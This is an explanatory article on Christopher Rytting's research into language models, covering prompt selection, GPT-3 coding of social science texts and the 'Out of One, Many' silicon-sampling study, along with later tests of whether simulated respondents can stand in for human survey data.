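# Christopher Rytting on simulated survey respondents and pluralistic alignment

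## Rytting's career and three studies of what language models can do

Christopher Michael Rytting is a computer scientist who studies language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of his research is about how closely these programs can reproduce the opinions and judgements of particular groups of people. Some of his later work is on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, and deals with cases where people disagree.

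Rytting's CV lists bachelor's degrees in economics and in applied and computational mathematics from Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah, both from 2017, a master's in computer science from 2020, and a BYU doctorate expected in April 2023. He did his doctoral work with David Wingate, a computer science professor who co-wrote every language-model paper on the CV. In *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), Rytting and five co-authors used a language model to imitate survey respondents. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) lists his affiliation as the University of Washington's computer science department.

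On his website, Rytting writes that the interest he probably cares about most is using language models to help people "think, feel, decide, etc. more deliberately", for instance about whether to quit a job or stay in a hard relationship. He has no doubt that they can help with such choices but leaves open whether they should. He finds alignment philosophically fraught and asks, among other questions, "To whom are we aligning?" He is much less excited about using simulated people to make existing studies cheaper than about using them to run studies that were impossible before, such as experiments on populations that researchers cannot reach. In a March 2023 BYU news article, *Can AI predict how you'll vote in the next election?*, he credits his belief in God and the commandment to love one's neighbour with helping to start the survey work.

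### Language models and conditioning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, given the text so far. This conditional distribution is written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), and the model generates text by repeatedly sampling a token from it and adding that token to the text. *Towards Coding Social Science Datasets with Language Models* (Rytting, Sorensen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model might assign a high probability to "go" and a low one to "fruit" after the words "Will you please", and the reverse after "Will you eat".

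Conditioning a language model means giving it text, called a prompt, that changes the probabilities of what it writes next. A prompt can contain a question, a few worked examples, or a description of the person whose answer the researcher wants.

A base model is trained only to predict text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If a user types in a question, a base model may answer it or may produce more questions, because some documents are lists of questions. Chatbots have also had post-training, which makes a base model follow instructions and match people's preferences. The usual methods fit a model to an average of those preferences. Sorensen and colleagues object to this in the 2024 roadmap because it treats disagreement between people as noise.

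Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of one narrow task. Rytting's first language-model paper used fine-tuning. The next two changed only the prompt, not GPT-3's parameters.

### Boxes, rooms and inductive bias

Many rules can fit a handful of examples. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some of those rules over others before there is enough data to choose between them. In *Leveraging the Inductive Bias of Large Language Models for Abstract Textual Reasoning*, Rytting and Wingate (2021) asked whether training on ordinary text gives a model a useful bias for learning rules about physical things. For example, a system that has learned to reason about stacking blocks might apply the same rule to stacking other objects, because the language that describes the world reflects some of its structure.

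They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model on short invented scenarios. In the container task, the text lists the objects in each container and then describes one move. For example, if the bin holds a ball and a snake, the box holds a quilt, and someone moves the quilt to the bin, the model should write that the bin now holds all three objects and the box is empty. In the navigation tasks, the text describes a map, with details such as the garden being west of the kitchen, and the model must either give a route between two rooms or name the room where a given route ends.

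Rytting and Wingate first compared the pre-trained T5 with an identical network that started from random parameters. They trained both on the same 1,000 container scenarios, and the pre-trained one did far better on both familiar and new kinds of scenario. They then varied one feature of the scenarios at a time to find out where the learned rules stopped working.

New words caused little trouble. After fine-tuning on the full list of about 36,000 nouns, the model wrote the final state of the containers exactly right in 79% of new scenarios built from those nouns, and in 78% of scenarios built from nouns it had never met in fine-tuning. Random strings of letters and digits cut the figure to 44%. Rytting and Wingate had also predicted that verbs in the place of nouns would actively confuse the model, and here the prediction failed: accuracy with verbs was 86%. (A version fine-tuned on only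 20 sensible nouns, such as "marble", did stumble over verbs.)

The model also mostly worked on larger scenes. It was trained on two to eight objects in two or three containers and tested on up to 19 objects and five containers. Its output was exactly right most of the time well outside the training range, and accuracy dropped at the top end because long answers were cut off. On maps, the model worked with more rooms than it had seen in training as long as the route was a single step.

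The model could not produce a correct route longer than the five-step maximum in its training data. Sometimes it wrote the correct directions but left off the last one. When it only had to name the room at the end of a route, however, it could handle longer routes on maps that formed a simple chain. Rytting and Wingate attributed the difference to the form of the answer, since a room name is always one word, while a longer route needs a longer sentence than any in the training data. The mix of training examples also mattered. Their first training set had few routes of four or five steps, and the model nearly always failed on those. A rebalanced set fixed that but made the model somewhat worse on two-step routes, and it still failed at six steps. The model seems to have learned a rule tied to the route lengths in its training set rather than a general rule for finding its way.

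They also built a combined task, in which someone carries an object through several rooms and puts it down. Models first trained on the container and navigation tasks learned the combined task faster, and ended up better at it, than a model trained on the combined task alone. The models with earlier training had 2,000 extra training steps, so some of their advantage may come from more training.

In the most direct test of the paper's thesis, Rytting and Wingate replaced the English around the nouns with gibberish, one invented word for each real one ("contains" became "sixnqkxb"). The structure of the scenarios stayed the same, so both versions should have been equally hard for a learner with no bias towards English, but the gibberish was harder for T5. Rytting and Wingate call this "a bit of evidence", which seems about right, because an invented word splits into more tokens than a common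 one and the longer strings could account for part of the gap.

### Choosing a prompt without an answer key

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can lead a model to quite different probabilities. Researchers who have examples with known answers can test several wordings on them and keep the most accurate. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to choose a wording without known answers. Rytting was one of three equal first authors.

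A template is the fixed wording around a slot for data, such as a question about whether a film review is positive, with a gap for the review. The method fills each candidate template with the same unlabelled inputs and records the probability of each possible answer. It then keeps the template with the highest mutual information between the input X and the model's answer Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

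H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a set of answer probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. H(Y) is the entropy of the answer probabilities after they are averaged over all inputs, while H(Y|X) is the average of the entropies calculated separately for each input. A template therefore scores well when the model is confident about each input but does not give the same answer to all of them.

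Suppose there are three templates and two equally likely reviews, the first positive and the second negative. Each pair below gives the model's probabilities for "positive" and "negative".

| Template | First review | Second review | H(Y) | H(Y\|X) | I(X;Y) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 2 of 2 |
| B | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
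| C | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 of 2 |

The method correctly rejects template B, with which the model gives the same answer for every review. But template C scores as highly as A, even though the model's answers are all the opposite of the correct ones. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so a template can score highly by making the model confident and consistently wrong. In practice, a more likely problem is a template that leads the model to sort reviews confidently by something other than sentiment.

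Sorensen and colleagues argue that the method should work because GPT-3 is likely to be calibrated, meaning that it is right about 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. Earlier research had found that networks tend to be calibrated if they pass over their training data only about once, and Sorensen and colleagues calculate that GPT-3 made 1.57 passes on average. Its confidence should therefore be related to its accuracy. This argument is grounds for hope rather than proof, and the main evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

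For each of eight standard datasets, they wrote 20 templates and ran 500 inputs through eight models of different sizes. On the largest, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the chosen template's accuracy was on average 90% of the way from the average template's to the best one's. If the average were 60% and the best 80%, for example, the chosen template would score 78%. The method picked the best template on three of the eight datasets and beat the average on all of them. Some of its misses probably made little difference to accuracy. On a question-answering dataset, a template with mutual information of 4.965 had 80% accuracy, and one with 4.950 had 82%.

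The method did worse where no template was any good. On a dataset that tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the best accuracy with GPT-3 was 54%, barely above chance. On that dataset and one other, accuracy would also have dropped sharply without one particular template. To guard against selecting a template that produces confident but wrong answers, Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the answers from the five highest-scoring templates. That did at least as well as combining all 20 on every dataset but one, with a quarter of the computing.

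When only a few labeled examples were available, selecting templates by mutual information worked better than selecting them by accuracy on those examples, but accuracy was often the better criterion when there were more.

### Coding texts for social scientists

In social science, coding a text means assigning it a category or a number according to a written rule, such as labeling a hearing as about housing or a survey answer as hostile. Researchers usually hire and train students to do it, have several of them code the same texts, and report how often they agree. Older software could do some of the coding, but typically only after people had coded thousands of examples by hand. Rytting and colleagues gave GPT-3 instructions, a list of categories where the task needed one, usually two or three coded examples, and then the text to code. They took the most probable category as GPT-3's code.

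They tried this on four collections of text. Two came from the Comparative Agendas Project, which sorts political documents into more than 20 policy areas. On 326 summaries of US congressional hearings, GPT-3 matched the project's original code 60% of the time, while three newly trained human coders matched it 63%, 66% and 55% of the time. On 560 *New York Times* front-page headlines, GPT-3 matched 55%, compared with 57%, 59%, 51% and 45% for four people who also saw only the headline. GPT-3 tended to do badly on the same categories that the humans found hard.

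Those percentages are an imperfect measure of accuracy because the "correct" code for each hearing is one earlier coder's judgement. GPT-3 did about as well as people on the task, but the new human coders often disagreed with that judgement and with one another.

The third collection held 7,675 short descriptions of typical Republicans and Democrats. Rytting and colleagues measured agreement between coders with the intraclass correlation, for which 0.75 to 0.9 usually counts as good, and checked whether it rose or fell when they added GPT-3 to three lightly trained human coders. It rose clearly for two of the five questions (whether a description was positive, and whether it mentioned social groups) and slightly for two more. It fell for whether a description mentioned personality traits, but the humans' own codes for that question correlated at only 0.07 to 0.08.

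The hardest comparison used statements from readers of *The Guardian*, which two intensively trained people had coded for populism. A statement counted as populist only if it mentioned both a virtuous people and a malicious elite. The two coders' intraclass correlation was 0.81, and adding GPT-3 as a coder lowered it to 0.77. A conventional classifier trained on 3,000 coded statements agreed with the human codes 86% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-3 given four examples. The claim that GPT-3 codes as well as people therefore holds best when the people are lightly trained and the task is fuzzy. Carefully trained coders still did somewhat better, though GPT-3 matched most of their quality with almost none of the labour.

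The group tried many formats for the headline prompt, and accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%, so wording mattered less than one might expect from the prompt-selection study.

### How labelling errors reach the results

Researchers usually code texts to use the codes in a statistical analysis. A model's average rate of agreement can be misleading there, because the result also depends on which texts the model gets wrong. Yang and Wang (2026) show this in *Benchmark Illusion* with simulated records of 10,000 patients, in which a drug raises the chance of a side effect by 1.0 on the scale of the analysis. When a labeller is 85% accurate and makes random mistakes, the estimated effect is 0.62. A second labeller is 93.6% accurate but misses side effects mainly in patients who took the drug, which gives an estimate of 0.37. A third is 93.8% accurate but misses them mainly in the other patients,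 which gives an estimate of 1.43.

The same thing happens with real data. Yang and Wang had eight language models relabel the news reports from a study of Russian state television, which had found that officials were more likely to be mentioned in good economic news than in bad. The labels from two of the models produced the opposite result.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by repeating 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and testing 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the variation the researchers could explain, so better prompts would do little to fix the problem. Wrong conclusions were no less common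 on tasks where human coders agreed with one another. This counts against the case Rytting and colleagues made in 2023, which was roughly that agreement between coders justifies giving the job to a model, though they tested the labels and not the conclusions that someone might draw from them.

A partial remedy is to have people code a random sample of the texts and use the differences between their codes and the model's to correct the whole analysis. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested this with three recent models on news sentences, online comments and protest reports. They found that it helps to keep the model's probabilities for every category instead of only its top choice, which is all that the GPT-3 study kept. With the simplest correction, using the probabilities reduced the error in the final estimates by 3% to 21%, but on the online comments two of the three models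 still gave worse estimates than the human sample alone. A more elaborate correction, which first learns from the sample how the model's output relates to human codes, beat the human sample alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset. With this correction, using the probabilities reduced the error by only 0.6% to 4%.

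## The 2023 study that used GPT-3 to imitate survey respondents

*Out of One, Many* used GPT-3 to answer survey questions in place of people, whereas the coding study used it to sort texts that people had written. Argyle and colleagues, three political scientists and three computer scientists at BYU, posted a first version in September 2022, and *Political Analysis* published the paper in February 2023.

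### Many biases in one model

Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had many biases, each tied to a social group, because its training text reflected many groups that combine ideas and attitudes in different ways. Most discussions of AI bias instead treat it as a single property of the whole system that engineers should try to reduce. On their account, a prompt that describes a churchgoing Republican should make the output resemble what such people say, and changing the description should change whose answers it resembles.

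They called the description a backstory: a short first-person text stating a real respondent's age, party, race and so on. A set of answers generated from many such backstories, one for each respondent, is a silicon sample. The method depends on what they named algorithmic fidelity, which is how closely the relations between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in human groups. They gave four criteria for it:

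1. Social science Turing test: people cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
2. Backward continuity: a reader can infer key parts of the backstory from the answer.
3. Forward continuity: the answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
4. Pattern correspondence: ideas, background and behaviour are related in the answers as they are in comparable human data.

The criteria have no numerical thresholds. Argyle and colleagues thought the right statistic would vary with the data and the field, so they asked instead for repeated support across several sources, measures and groups. This is reasonable for a first study, but it makes failure hard to define, because they didn't say how much a bad result for one group should lower confidence.

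They also claimed a match for groups, not for individuals. Suppose 70% of people with a certain backstory voted for Trump, and a model sampled "Trump" 70% of the time. The model would match the group's vote split exactly, but its answer would match that of a randomly chosen person in the group only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

### Replacing the model's population with a survey's

The people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. To see how this affects a model's answers, let V be a vote and B a background. The share of people who vote a certain way is the sum, over all backgrounds, of how people with each background vote times how common that background is:

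P(V) = Σ P(V|B) P(B)

A model prompted with no backstory relies on the distribution of backstories in its training text, P(B). Silicon sampling instead takes P(B) from a representative survey and uses the model only for P(V|B), the probability of a vote given a backstory. Argyle and colleagues used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running US survey of voters. The researcher gives the model one backstory per respondent and averages the results.

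In a toy example with invented numbers, the true Republican vote is 30% among the young and 60% among the old, and 40% of voters are young.

| Case | Republican vote, young | Republican vote, old | Share who are young | Republican total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own mix of people | 30% | 60% | 70% | 39% |
| Survey's mix of people | 30% | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| Survey's mix, model wrong about the old | 30% | 45% | 40% | 39% |
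| Survey's mix, model wrong about both | 45% | 50% | 40% | 48% |

Changing the mix corrects the total from 39% to 48%, but only if the model already has P(V|B) right. In the third case, the mix is correct but the total is as wrong as before. In the last case, two errors cancel, so a correct total does not show that the model is right about either group. Argyle and colleagues acknowledged this assumption and tried to test it with their three experiments.

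### Four words about the other party

The first experiment used an earlier survey that asked Americans for four words describing Republicans and four describing Democrats. Argyle and colleagues wrote backstories for 2,107 of the respondents, giving their ideology, party, race, gender, income and age, and ended each prompt where GPT-3 should supply the first word. Given the backstory of a white, conservative man who was a strong Republican, GPT-3 described Democrats as "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". For an extremely liberal Hispanic man, it described Republicans as "Ignorant", "Racist", "Misogynist" and "Homophobic".

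The group then hired 2,873 people online to judge 7,675 lists, of which GPT-3 had written slightly more than half. Each rater described the content of eight lists, then guessed whether a person or a computer had written each of eight others. Raters called 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists human, a difference chance could easily explain. That satisfies the first criterion, but the test was easy because four words give a reader little evidence of who wrote them. Raters attributed nearly 40% of the human lists to a computer.

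The lists were also similar in content. Raters judged 38.6% of the human lists and 39.9% of GPT-3's to be extreme. GPT-3's lists mentioned personality traits somewhat less often than the human lists (66.8% versus 72.6%) and social groups about eight percentage points more often.

Raters also guessed whether each writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. They were right for 59.5% of human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing. The writer's party was harder to recognise in GPT-3's lists, even though every backstory had stated it. The 59.5% and 52.2% figures are regression estimates for one type of writer, a white Democratic woman of average age and income. In Argyle and colleagues' full results, accuracy was about 10 points lower for Republican writers and 28 points lower for independents, which is below chance for both human and GPT-3 lists by independents.

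### Votes in three elections

For the second experiment, Argyle and colleagues built backstories from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 ANES. Each backstory included the respondent's race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance and whether they discussed politics. The 2012 and 2016 versions added state of residence and feelings about the American flag. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the respondent had voted for.

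The group read GPT-3's probabilities for the next token rather than having it write an answer. They added up the probabilities of tokens that pointed to each major candidate (for Trump, these included "Trump", "Donald" and "Republican"), ignored all others and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. This gave Trump a probability of 96% for a 29-year-old churchgoer from Louisiana who was a strong Republican, and 24% for a 23-year-old from Mississippi who leaned Democratic.

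| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.391 | 0.404 | −1.3 |
| 2016 | 0.432 | 0.477 | −4.5 |
| 2020 | 0.472 | 0.412 | +6.0 |

Argyle and colleagues describe the differences as relatively small, but they would be large for a pollster. Among ANES respondents in 2020, Biden led Trump by 17.6 points, and in the silicon sample he led by 5.6.

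GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 result also tested whether the method worked on an election held after that text was written, and it worked reasonably well. However, Argyle and colleagues named both candidates and their parties in the 2020 prompt, so a model that had learned how Republicans and Democrats usually vote needed little other information about that year.

They next compared votes person by person, counting GPT-3's prediction as a Republican vote if it put the probability of one above 0.5. Their main statistic was the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely two yes-or-no variables are related, assuming each records whether a value on a hidden continuous scale passes a cut-off. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

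| Group | Correlation, 2012 | Correlation, 2016 | Correlation, 2020 | Same vote, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Independents who lean to a party | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 89% |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 82% |
| Moderates | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 77% |
| Pure independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 53% |

Argyle and colleagues treat pure independents as the one exception, and point out that political scientists also expect these voters to be hard to predict, since they tend to know and care less about politics. That is fair, but the rest of the table shows the same pattern: the match is nearly perfect for people whose party almost always predicts their vote, and gets worse as party becomes less predictive.

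High agreement can also be easy to reach in a group that votes almost as a bloc. GPT-3 matched the votes of 95% of liberals in 2016, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25 for them, compared with 0.73 for the whole sample.

### How much party and ideology explain

In their supplement, Argyle and colleagues removed parts of the 2016 backstories to see which ones mattered (an ablation). GPT-3 could predict votes from party alone or from ideology alone, and party worked better. Since each can stand in for the other, removing only one understates how much the pair contributes. When they removed both, the remaining eight details together still predicted votes better than any one of them did alone, so GPT-3 was combining information. Including state or interest in politics made predictions slightly worse.

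Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models (LLMs) Good Social Predictors?*, measured the loss by repeating the 2016 task with GPT-3.5, a later model. It predicted 90.82% of votes correctly with full backstories and 61.60% without party and ideology. Always naming the more popular candidate would have been right about 52% of the time, so removing two of the ten details eliminated about three quarters of the model's advantage over that rule.

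Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the other eight details are less informative about how people vote. Yang and colleagues also trained a random forest, a conventional classifier, on 80% of the respondents, and its accuracy fell from 90.29% with full backstories to 69.22% with only those eight details. GPT-3.5 matched the classifier when given full backstories, even though it had seen no examples from the survey. But the classifier predicted votes better from race, age, church attendance and the other remaining details, which are where a rich model of social groups ought to help most.

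Other information can also leak into the prediction when a profile leaves out someone's politics. In *Towards More Accurate US Presidential Election via Multi-step Reasoning* (2024), removing ideology from the simulated ANES voters raised Trump's predicted share to 63.25% for 2016, when he won, and lowered it to 30.14% for 2020, when he lost. The model may have relied instead on what it had read about the results.

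Presidential votes are also unusually easy to predict from a person's background. Hu and Collier found in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) that background variables, including political attitudes, explained about 72% of the variation in the 2012 ANES vote. In ten datasets where people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, the available background variables explained at most 11%. A backstory can't improve predictions of such ratings much, however good the model is. The vote task also didn't require a very capable model. Argyle and colleagues found that a free model with 6 billion parameters rivalled the much larger GPT-3.

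It is still reasonable to include party in a backstory, since surveys routinely ask for it and a political scientist would use it too. But a high correlation on votes mostly shows that GPT-3 had learned how partisans vote. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-3 had the subtler knowledge of social groups on which the paper's argument depends.

### Predicting the twelfth answer from eleven

In the third, broader experiment, Argyle and colleagues turned the 2016 ANES into a mock interview with twelve questions. They filled in a respondent's real answers to eleven questions and had GPT-3 answer the remaining one. Repeating this for each question took more than 50,000 prompts. They then combined turnout and vote choice into one item, leaving eleven, and kept the 1,781 respondents for whom every answer was complete.

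To measure how strongly two items were related, they used Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the counts of each pair of answers differ from those expected if the two questions were unrelated, n is the number of people, and k is the number of possible answers to the question with fewer options. V runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one answer determines the other). The group calculated V once with only human answers and once with GPT-3's answer to one of the two questions. The mean difference was 0.026, and they called the overall pattern "a stunning correspondence".

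Positive and negative differences cancel in that mean. Ignoring sign, the 110 differences in the paper's supplement average 0.054, about a third of the average human relationship of 0.16. The comparisons that involve age also make GPT-3's match to the human data look closer. With 73 possible ages and 1,781 people, V is near 0.2 even for unrelated questions, and all the age figures, human and GPT-3, lie between 0.18 and 0.24. Without the age comparisons, the average difference is 0.063.

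GPT-3 preserved the strongest political relationships. Cramér's V between party and vote was 0.47 in the human data and 0.37 with GPT-3's answers, and between ideology and party it was 0.37 and 0.32. GPT-3 did worse on religion. V between ideology and church attendance was 0.28 in the human data but 0.07 when GPT-3 supplied the answer about church attendance.

The share of GPT-3's simulated respondents giving each answer was sometimes far from the share in the real survey. About half of the real respondents were men, but GPT-3 answered "male" for about 80% of them. It answered "white" for nearly everyone, and it predicted an advanced degree for 0.2% of people when about 20% had one. Half of its simulated voters chose "someone else" for president in 2016, compared with a tenth of the real voters.

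This is a serious problem for the method, because Argyle and colleagues wrote that they expected the overall distribution of answers to match in a large enough sample. It also affects how to read the vote experiment, where they kept only the probabilities for the two main candidates and so could not have detected an excess of votes for anyone else. The same model gave a very different result when prompted about the same election in another format.

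### Piloting a study and replacing its respondents

Argyle and colleagues recommend silicon samples mainly for the stage before a human study. A researcher could use one to try out question wordings, choose between measures, look for relationships worth testing and plan the analysis. The samples are cheap to generate, at $29 for the word lists, $75 for the three elections and $1,428 for the mock interviews. If a silicon sample shows a relationship that does not exist, the human study will usually expose the mistake.

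A pilot can still do harm by hiding a real relationship. Among real respondents, interest in politics and discussing politics had a V of 0.40, one of the strongest relationships in the data. When GPT-3 supplied the answer about discussing politics, V was 0.16. A researcher who used the silicon sample to decide which questions to keep could reasonably drop the one about discussing politics, and the human survey could not then correct the error.

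Argyle and colleagues also go further than piloting, calling models "surrogates for human respondents" and describing their use "prior to or in the absence of human data". Replacing respondents is a much bigger step, because nobody then collects the answers that would reveal a wrong P(V|B). Argyle and colleagues say researchers must first establish algorithmic fidelity for the model and topic in question. But doing so takes human answers on that topic, so the condition is easiest to meet where researchers least need a silicon sample. Researchers would also have to repeat the check for each new model, since Lyman et al. (2025) found that post-training changes how well a model simulates opinions. The three experiments support careful piloting in US politics but not replacing respondents, and the answer shares in the third are evidence against replacement.

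A month before the BYU group posted the first version of its paper, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) described simulated participants who differed only in surname and title, such as Mr or Ms. With the largest model tested, the simulated participants reproduced the findings of three earlier human studies. By 2023, as Hu and Collier note, results like these had started a debate about whether models could replace human subjects.

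The group was cautious in public. "It's not replacing humans," Ethan Busby, one of the political scientists, said in BYU's March 2023 article, which describes the method as a way to pre-test surveys and messages. But the article also made the stronger claim that the study "proves" AI can answer complex survey questions like a real human. The Daily Herald, a Utah newspaper, ran the same text under the headline "BYU: Study proves AI can respond to complex questions like real humans".

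Argyle and colleagues also warned about misuse. A model that accurately imitates a group could help someone target that group with misinformation, manipulation or fraud, for instance by testing which version of a false message works best. They thought private actors would inevitably use models this way, and argued that open research, accountable to the community, was essential for recognising and preventing the abuse.

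## Tests of simulated respondents since 2023

Argyle and colleagues asked for repeated checks across topics, measures and groups before anyone relied on a silicon sample. Other researchers have since run many of these checks, and the results depend heavily on whether the model had to reproduce an average, the effect of an experiment, one person's answers or the differences between groups.

### Early critiques

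In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the models' answer probabilities with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the prompt told the model which group to answer for.

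Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, used a method closer to the BYU one. They gave ChatGPT personas based on real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES, then had it rate various social and political groups on the survey's "feeling thermometers", which run from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied too little, which makes estimates based on them look more certain than they are. Regressions on the simulated answers also gave different coefficients from regressions on the human answers.

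Bisbee and colleagues got different results when they changed the prompt slightly. The same prompt also produced a different distribution of answers in July 2023 than it had in April, after changes to the underlying system. A researcher who depends on a company's model may therefore be unable to repeat their own study a few months later.

### Predicting the effect of an experiment

Some of the best results for simulation came on a different task, predicting the results of survey experiments. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and the researcher compares their answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 such experiments on US samples, with 476 treatment effects and about 105,000 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of varied Americans under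 each condition. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, so the model was not simply recalling results.

This is impressive, but it says little about whether a simulated poll would be accurate. An average treatment effect is a difference between two averages:

effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it

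Any error that affects both groups equally cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. Suppose 40% of people support a policy without a message and 45% support it after reading one. A model that estimates 60% and 65% gets the 5-point effect right, even though both estimates of support are 20 points too high.

A correlation can also be high when the predicted effects are the wrong size. If a model predicted every effect at twice its true size, the correlation would still be 1. GPT-4's predictions were too large on average, but they could help a researcher choose the most promising of ten messages, since that only requires getting the order roughly right.

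### Simulating particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, replaced the short backstory with a two-hour interview. They interviewed 1,052 Americans, gave GPT-4o each transcript, and asked it to answer as that person would on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US attitudes. The participants also took the survey twice, two weeks apart.

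The simulations matched people's answers about 69% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the paper's headline result of 85%. Simulations given only demographic details scored 71% on the same scale, so the interviews made the simulations much more accurate.

The 85% figure does not by itself show that the simulations captured how people differ. Suppose 70% of people choose the same answer to a question, and people repeat their own answers 80% of the time. A program that always gave the majority answer would score 70/80, or 87.5%, without using any information about individuals. To test whether a simulation captures differences between people, one needs to check whether the people who score higher on a question also have simulations that score higher.

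*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their digital twins. A digital twin is a simulation of one real person, in this case built from their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 19 preregistered studies and 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins and their humans was only 0.20. The twins were also only modestly more accurate than the same model with no personal information. In September 2026, Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins still did not replicate the views of the people they simulated.

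The two studies used different questions and different information about each person, so part of the difference in their results may be real. But they also used different measures, and a score of 85% on one is compatible with a low correlation on the other.

### Differences between groups

Silicon sampling doesn't need to predict each individual correctly, since Argyle and colleagues claimed a match only for groups. The 2026 tests challenge that claim more directly.

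Pew Research Center, which surveys random samples of Americans, published the most prominent of these tests in September. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls of real people. They concluded that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

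The 2023 study's near-perfect match for strong partisans concerned only their votes, and Republicans disagree with one another about many other things.

Exaggerated differences may seem to contradict the finding by Bisbee and colleagues that simulated answers vary too little. Both can happen at once, because the total variation in a set of answers has two parts:

total variation = variation within groups + variation between groups

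Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are the same size. If a model gives every simulated person the most likely answer for their party, simulated support is 100% among Democrats and 0% among Republicans. This removes all disagreement within each party and widens the gap between them from 20 points to 100. Overall support is still correct at 50%.

Verasight, a polling firm, has found this pattern of accurate totals and inaccurate subgroups several times. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulated ones doing badly, but it has published its methods and numbers in some detail. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* recounts that the simulated results in the firm's first test came within four points of the human totals on frequently asked political questions. The average error for subgroups was 10 points, and it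 reached 30 for the smallest.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, from June 2026, reports that simulated totals came within about 2 points on President Trump's approval and on which party people would vote for in Congress, but were as much as 12.8 points off on newer questions. On one newer question, about whether to limit local zoning rules to allow more homebuilding, the model got the leading answer wrong and produced almost no "don't know" responses. Estimates for Hispanic and Black respondents were off by about 15 points on average. The model predicted that about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him.

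Approval ratings and party votes are among the most heavily reported survey results in the United States. A model has probably been trained on many similar polls, so accuracy on those questions is weak evidence that it would be accurate on questions nobody has asked before, where a substitute for a survey would be most useful.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) extended the test beyond elections, comparing three leading models' answers with results from ten high-quality US and Canadian surveys on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The prompts described people by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer.

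That comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the average comes from the human survey, which the models did not have. If support is 40% in one group and 60% in another, predicting the average of 50% for both is off by 10 points each time. A model that predicts 55% and 75% is off by 15 points each time, even though it gets the gap between the groups exactly right. So a model can do worse than the average and still capture something about how groups differ.

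Ratto's other results make that defence less convincing. The models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and they exaggerated differences on some topics and compressed them on others. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Researchers could scale the differences down if models always exaggerated them by the same amount, but there is no such simple correction when the direction of the error depends on the topic. Ratto also found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

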